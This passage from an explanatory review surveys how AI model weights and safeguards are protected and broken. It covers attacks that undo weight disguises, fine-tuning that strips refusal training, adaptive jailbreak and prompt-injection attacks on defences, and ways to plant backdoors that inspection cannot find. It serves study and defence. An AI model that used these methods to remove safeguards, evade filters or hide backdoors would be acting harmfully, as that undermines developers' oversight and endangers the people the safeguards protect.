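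The TEE can correct for a disguise with little computation only if the disguise has a simple structure, which an attacker can look for. Scaling and reordering never mix two columns. Other designs add a mask, meaning numbers that the TEE later subtracts, but the mask has to be either sparse, so that it changes few of the weights, or built from a few repeated patterns. Some designs save computation by preparing secret values in advance and reusing them, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) show in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this reuse makes such designs vulnerable.

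### Matching columns by direction

Wang and colleagues noticed that scaling and reordering the columns leave each column's direction unchanged. If each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling changes its length and reordering changes its place in the list. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions either, because the private model still relies on what the public model learned.

The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, the attacker compares each public column with each released one:

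| | Released (6, 8.4) | Released (5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Public (1, 0) | 0.581 | 0.995 |
| Public (3, 4) | 0.9997 | 0.677 |

The two high values show that the columns were swapped. The attacker then shrinks each released column to the length of its public counterpart and gets about (0.995, 0.0995) and (2.91, 4.07). The first is within 1% of the corresponding private column, and the second is within about 3%.

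Real columns are easier to tell apart, because unrelated arrows in hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between two columns as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. On average, a private column was 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next closest public column.

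Their attack, ArrowMatch, pairs the columns in this way and adjusts their lengths. The attacker then trains the result briefly on data collected by querying the model, using less than 1% as much data as the owner did. The researchers tested the attack on five published disguises, using four models and seven datasets, and it put more than 99.9% of the columns back in place. On an image-recognition task with 100 categories, the copies were right 87% to 90% of the time. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 93%, and one with only the public model and the same small amount of data reached 44%.

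Two of the five designs had extra protection, but it didn't help much in either case. SOTER kept a fifth of the weights inside the TEE. TSQP trained the private model to differ from the public one, but could not push the two far apart without making the private one less accurate.

Designers had commonly tested their disguises against an attacker who takes the released weights as they are and trains from there. Wang and colleagues repeated that test, and the attacker did worse than someone who ignored the released weights. The disguises passed, but this was very little evidence of their security because the attacker did not try to undo them.

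### One shared mask and a borrowed hardness assumption

Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions. It adds a different multiple of one secret column, the mask, to each private column and then reorders the columns. The correction takes little computation because the TEE multiplies each input by the mask only once, then subtracts the right multiple of that product from each answer.

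To see the effect in the example, give every column a third entry of 0 and let the mask be (0, 0, 1). (ArrowCloak's real mask is a random combination of all the private columns in the layer.) Adding 20 times the mask to one column and subtracting 30 times the mask from the other gives:

```
released columns:   (6, 8.4, 20)    (5, 0.5, -30)
```

The public column (1, 0, 0) now has a cosine of 0.27 with the first released column and 0.16 with the second, so comparing directions gives the wrong match. In tests on real models, the masked columns were nearly as far from their originals as random columns were. An attacker's copy made with ArrowMatch was on average only 10% more accurate than one made without the released weights.

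Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving the slightly wrong equations of learning with errors (LWE). They observed that the public and released weights are related like this:

```
public weights  =  released weights × secret  +  (public − private)
```

A learning with errors (LWE) problem has the same form, in which known numbers equal known coefficients multiplied by a secret, plus a small error. Here the secret is whatever undoes the disguise. The scheme's designers rounded everything to whole numbers, checked that the differences between the public and private weights were distributed like LWE errors, and concluded that an attacker would have to solve LWE.

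*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) explained why this does not follow. To show that a disguise is as hard to break as LWE, its designer must show that anyone who could break the disguise could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues had instead rewritten their own problem to look like LWE, which shows at best that anyone who could solve LWE could also break ArrowCloak. There may be an easier way to break it. For example, the licence check can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula, so a fast method for 3-SAT would find the code 4821, but an attacker can find it more easily by solving the equation.

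The rounding in ArrowCloak's argument is also wrong. The argument scales its numbers to make them whole without correcting for the extra factor. For example, multiplying each number in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by 10 gives 5 × 4 = 2, which is false.

LWE also requires random coefficients, with errors chosen independently of them. In ArrowCloak, both come from the same private weights. Checking only the distribution of the errors can't detect this, and most of the models failed even that check. In one image model, only 1 of the 48 layers had errors with the required bell-shaped distribution. All 73 layers of the language model BERT passed, but Liu and colleagues still recovered its weights.

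### Removing the mask

Their attack, ArrowRevelio, relies on every column containing some multiple of the same mask. In the example, an attacker who knew that the mask pointed along the third axis could ignore the third entry of every column and compare directions as before.

The attacker has to find the mask's direction first. Two columns are too few for this, but a real layer has hundreds, and the mask stretches all of them along the same line. The attack works as follows:

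1. Subtract the average column from all the released ones, and find the direction in which they vary most. A standard method called singular value decomposition does this.
2. Remove that direction from both the public and the released columns.
3. Pair the remaining columns by cosine, using each one exactly once.
4. For each pair, estimate the scale and the amount of mask, and use these to undo the disguise.

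In the three models for which Liu and colleagues measured it, the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. The recovered classifiers agreed with the private models on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needs no queries or training data. For BERT it took less than 12 seconds.

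A natural repair is to use several masks instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on a version of BERT trained to decide whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Masks | Columns matched | Same answer as private model | TEE's work, compared with doing all the multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
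| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The attacker can still match the columns, because the masks are as easy to find as before. But removing the masks also removes any part of the private weights that lies in the same directions, and 512 masks cover two thirds of the 768 dimensions. The copy then agrees with the private model about as often as a coin toss would. With that many masks, correcting the answers takes the TEE as much arithmetic as doing the multiplications itself, so the company gains nothing by using the graphics chip.

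The figures for 256 and 512 masks may also overstate the protection, because Liu and colleagues did not train the recovered models further. An attacker who had matched the columns and collected some data, as in ArrowMatch, might have repaired part of the damage.

### Breaking the whole family

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio each exploit a weakness of particular disguises, which a designer might hope to avoid by combining several. In September 2026 Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed how little that can achieve. They found that seven published designs use only four cheap operations: adding a sparse mask, adding a mask built from a few directions, scaling columns and reordering columns. They proved that any affordable sequence of these operations, however long, is equivalent to using each of them once:

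```
released = (private + sparse mask + few-direction mask), scaled, reordered
```

An attack on this combined form therefore works on all of them. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses the weights released at several times. Many designs change the disguise regularly to stop an attacker from gradually learning it, but each change gives the attacker another view of the same private weights.

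To line up two views, the attacker takes 32 columns from each and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns contain. Suppose each view's mask adds two directions. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the count is 36, which is 32 plus 4 for the masks. If one column differs, the count is 37. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can match each column in one view to its counterpart in the other. With four views lined up, the attacker can solve equations for the mask and subtract it. The rest of the attack resembles ArrowMatch, with an extra step to guess which weights the sparse mask changed.

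Changing the disguise more often can therefore make the weights easier to steal. Vendors of white-box cryptography change the key along with the program, but the model's weights stay the same under each new disguise.

Zhou and colleagues tested five published disguises and the combined form on ten combinations of model and task. Copies that an attacker made from the disguised weights were right about 90% of the time on average, compared with 91% for copies made from the undisguised weights and 63% for copies made without any private weights. One of the five disguises was LoRO, for which Xiong (2025) had reported that stolen copies were slightly worse than those made without the weights. The tests covered only how each design disguises its weights, not complete products.

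Zhou and colleagues then proposed two new operations. One makes each released column a mixture of two private columns, and the other mixes the rows in a similar way. With both operations added, Collapse produced copies that were right only 62% of the time, no better on average than copies made without the private weights. The overhead was about the same as ArrowCloak's.

Individual results varied widely around the average. On one task, the attacker's copy was still 1.31 times as accurate as one made without the weights. Zhou and colleagues also used Collapse without adapting it to the new operations, and they say they do not claim general security. ArrowCloak had looked equally good when ArrowMatch was the only attack on it. Other designs continue to appear, including one in *SLIM* by Wang, Guan and colleagues, who consider the existing schemes either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

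### A near-copy to compare against

Much of this repeats the history of ad hoc obfuscation. ArrowCloak made each column look random by itself, and Liu and colleagues broke it by analysing all the columns together, much as attackers broke white-box AES by combining its tables. ArrowCloak's LWE argument has the same gap as the NP-hardness proofs for flattening, since neither showed that an attacker would have to solve the hard problem.

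Someone attacking a fine-tuned model can often download the public model it was tuned from, which is nearly identical and has nothing hidden in it. Attackers of licence checks and white-box ciphers usually have no such program. With the public model, the attacker can recognise each private column and tell when an attempt to remove the disguise has worked.

The attacks depend heavily on having the right public model. When Liu and colleagues attacked a disguised GPT-2 using a separately trained model of the same shape, they matched only 0.09% of the columns. The copy's accuracy fell from 91% to 52%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. But a company can't protect its model just by hiding which public model it started from, because an attacker can try every public model of the right shape and see which one produces clear matches. On Liu and colleagues' measure of clarity, the right model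 scored 0.80 and the wrong one 0.01.

If a company trains its own model from scratch and never publishes a version of it, an attacker has no public original to compare it with. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simpler disguises might then be good enough, though none of these papers tests that. The largest model tested had about 1.5 billion weights, and the private versions had all been fine-tuned fairly briefly. Longer training might move the columns far enough from their public originals to make matching harder. It would also cost more, and companies start from a public model mainly to avoid the cost of training.

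## What the history implies for other ways of protecting AI

Obfuscation mostly helps software vendors hide how a program works, which is of little use to the owner of a trained model because the model is already hard to read. Even the company that trained it cannot work out why it refuses a request by looking at a billion weights. A thief does not need to understand the weights, since anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further. Disguising the weights is an exception, because it is meant to make a stolen file useless.

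Unreadable weights do not stop an attacker from changing a model's behaviour. To disable a program's licence check, an attacker has to find one jump among thousands of instructions. To change a model's behaviour, an attacker can fine-tune it on examples of the desired behaviour, which adjusts the relevant weights without the attacker having to find them. In this respect, a model is easier to alter than an ordinary program.

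### Safeguards trained into open models

Companies train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons. An attacker who has the model file can easily remove this refusal behaviour, like the comparison in the licence check. Developers of open-weight models publish that file for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can never take such a release back or see what people do with it.

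A tamper-resistant safeguard is designed to survive fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure its strength in training steps, each of which changes the weights slightly. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps. Others later claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

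Hossain and colleagues then tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences. They ran nine kinds of attack on each model, with many settings for each, as a determined attacker would. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted only attacks that removed at most a tenth of the model's score on a test of general ability. For every model, the most effective attack scored above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest attack score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defence, but it also cut the model's score on the ability test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

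Many of these defences work by making fine-tuning slow. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one that provably slows ordinary training without changing the model's answers. The paper also proves that an attacker who understands any defence in this broad class can restore the original speed by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Control-flow flattening was also weak against attackers who understood how it worked.

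Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about certain biological topics, which made up about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material. Filtering is like releasing a software demo with the paid features deleted rather than obfuscated, so an attacker has to supply what is missing. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

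A re-test in October 2026 cast doubt on how much of the measured resistance came from the filtering. The same function can be written with different weights. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by 60 and then by 0.1, but an identical training step changes the two by different amounts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in this spirit, which took almost no computation and left their answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps:

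| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one, and an unfavourable rewriting made the unfiltered model look as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. That claims more than their data support, since they ran each model only three times, for far fewer than 10,000 steps. The rewritten filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, though results varied by about that much between runs. But the experiment does show that a count of training steps partly measures how the model happens to be written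 down. The potency scores of 1997 had a similar fault, since adding a useless test to a program raised its score.

### Hiding the attacker's signal

Researchers had already learned from work on adversarial examples how misleading such measurements can be. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a model misclassifies it. Attackers usually find these images by following the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to push the model towards a wrong answer.

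Suppose a defender makes the model round every pixel value before using it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack program how to change the image. But the model still makes the same mistakes, and because rounding barely changes an image, an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. HoseMocha had protected Java programs in much the same way, by crashing one decompiler.

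The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples and did not hide the gradient. The stronger one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims.

Language models brought the problem back. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against prompts that make a model break its developer's rules or obey instructions planted in a document. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or generic search programs. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are some of their results, which come from different tests and so do not rank the defences:

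| Type of defence | Example | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95% |

MELON illustrates Kerckhoffs' rule. It runs the model a second time with a prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know, and looks for suspicious actions that occur in both runs. Keeping the method secret helped, but not much. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it.

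None of these attacks requires possession of the model, so the lesson also applies to models that companies do not release. The failures have more to do with how people test defences than with obfuscation itself. Schrittwieser and Kochberger had found that research on software protection also neglected adaptive attackers.

### Models kept on a server

Collberg and colleagues recommended in 1997 that a vendor keep its most valuable code on a server. Most leading AI companies do this with their best models, which prevents customers from copying the weights or fine-tuning the safeguards away without permission. It does not prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

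Nobody knows how to recover a large language model exactly by asking it questions, but a competitor does not need an exact copy. A model that gives similar answers on useful tasks is valuable even if its weights are completely different. The owner cannot prevent this kind of copying by withholding the answers, because customers pay for them.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters, a US official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers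 considered it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Outsiders have no good way to separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research.

Even virtual black-box obfuscation would not prevent distillation, which needs only black-box access. Keeping the model on a server protects it better, because the owner can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone running an obfuscated model on their own computer could query it as often as they liked without anyone noticing.

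### Chips closed to their owners

A company that wants to run its model in someone else's data centre can use confidential computing, which extends TEEs to servers. Nvidia has offered it on graphics chips since the H100 generation. The chip keeps the model in protected memory while running it, so the company doesn't have to split the computation between a slow TEE and an exposed graphics chip. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which chip and software are running. The company can check this before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

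This protects the weights well against an intruder or a dishonest employee who controls only the machine's software, but less well against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record encrypted traffic between a server processor and its memory. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and the resulting patterns let the researchers recover the keys that sign attestations. With those keys they could make an AI workload on an Nvidia chip look protected when it was not. Another attack from that autumn, Battering RAM, used a $50 device against older memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks.

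Protections on phones and other small devices have a similar record. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that isolation makes attacks harder but that many studies have bypassed it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes existing defences as partial and costly.

One advantage of hardware protection over ad hoc obfuscation is that fewer people can attack it, because a physical attacker has to reach a machine, whereas a game cracker can work on a downloaded file. But model weights are the same in every data centre, so a thief has to succeed only once. The owner therefore relies largely on the locks and staff of every building that houses the model.

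### Obfuscating a whole model

If provable obfuscation were fast enough, a company could apply it to a model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that this follows from iO for circuits, because one can convert a neural network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a neural network.

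The most attractive use of obfuscation would be a filter that attackers cannot remove. If a company releases an ordinary model with a filter that replaces every answer on a forbidden subject with a refusal, an attacker can delete the filter. With VBB security, the attacker could only ask questions and receive filtered answers, and could not fine-tune the hidden model. But the 2001 theorem rules out VBB obfuscation for programs in general, and nobody has shown that useful AI models are an exception.

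The guarantee from iO depends on the existence of a second model of the same size that never learned the forbidden subject but answers and refuses exactly as the filtered model does. If such a model exists, anything an attacker could efficiently extract from the obfuscated filtered model could also be extracted from the second model, because iO is best-possible obfuscation. The company would not have to build the second model, but it would have to be confident that one exists. The two models must agree on every possible input, and nobody knows how to establish that for a large model.

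Obfuscation would also preserve the filter's mistakes. If some odd phrasing gets a forbidden answer out of the original, it will get the same answer out of the obfuscated copy. An attacker could search for such phrasings at home without risking the loss of an account. Obfuscating only the filter would take less computation but would be pointless, since the attacker could run the rest of the model without it. Obfuscation also wouldn't prevent anyone from copying the whole model. It would hurt honest users too, since many of them download open weights to study or adapt them.

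Obfuscation currently requires too much computation for any of this. By Buterin's estimate, it would make even the licence check, which involves one multiplication, far too slow to run. A language model with 1.5 billion weights performs roughly 1.5 billion multiplications for every token it generates.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Obfuscation can also hide things from people with good reason to look for them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

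"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a method for adding a backdoor to any model, such as one that decides loan applications for a bank, that the bank can't detect if it can only query the model. The backdoored model checks whether the insignificant digits in an application contain a valid digital signature on the rest of the application, and changes its decision if they do. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an application that the original and backdoored models treat differently. But a bank that had the model's code could see the signature check.

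Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of network, even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. An inspector could detect this only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. However, one of these backdoors gives its owner little power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can find even better ways to fool that model.

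With iO, Kalavasis and colleagues can hide a backdoor in any neural network, provided that honest companies also obfuscate their models before delivery. The disabled licence check from an earlier section helps to explain why this is possible. Suppose the model applies a pseudorandom generator *G* to the insignificant digits and changes its decision if the result equals a stored value *v*:

1. If *v* is a long random string, *G* almost certainly never produces it. The extra check does nothing, so iO hides whether the model contains it.
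2. If *v* is *G*(*s*) for a secret *s*, the check works for anyone who knows *s*. But nobody can efficiently distinguish an output of *G* from a random string, so this model looks the same as one with a useless check.

An inspector therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. A buyer can avoid this danger by refusing obfuscated models, which are too slow to use anyway.

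Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor in a neural network without using obfuscation. Their networks begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input. The trainer chooses these numbers so that adding a secret pattern to any input hardly changes the output, which could make a harmful input look like a harmless one. The resulting weights are statistically almost the same as honestly chosen ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Finding such a pattern without the trainer's help is as hard as certain lattice problems. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, which train their first layer. A trainer can also reveal the pattern to prove who made the model.

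A common way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to slip examples of the trigger into its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who rely only on the labels of such examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from a set of examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it. But the defender must first obtain those examples, which may be difficult if the trigger is rare. The result does not apply to a trainer who sets weights or random numbers directly.

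Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. The buyer could also add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if the buyer knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. Too much noise would spoil the model's ordinary answers.

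### The case for imperfect barriers

Many researchers who expect individual safeguards to fail still want developers to use them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls developers the first line of defence for open-weight models and urges them to build in safeguards, though it concedes that the techniques are at an early stage. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tried but still recommend filters as one layer, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. O'Brien and colleagues likewise propose data filtering as one layer among several.

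This is reasonable if most of the people a barrier has to stop are careless or not very determined. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from attacks by people with skill and money, and consider slower fine-tuning useful against accidental misuse. *TamperBench* gives some support for this. A defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with 2% harmful examples. Neither of the two defences tested this way kept the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack.

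Several layers protect better than one only if no single method defeats them all. O'Brien and colleagues found that training-data filtering and a safeguard added afterwards covered some of each other's weaknesses, but a combined attack got past both. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not stop their attacks either. A server owner can also add other kinds of layers, such as monitoring and closing accounts, but a developer who publishes the weights gives these up.

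Delaying attackers is also less useful once a model's weights are published. A few weeks without a crack are worth a lot to a game publisher, but a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous for years. Delay helps mainly if other people use the time, for example to fix software flaws that the model could exploit. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards, others can download the altered copy without any skill. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to set stricter limits on what a model can do before they release its weights, because they cannot correct a mistake afterward.
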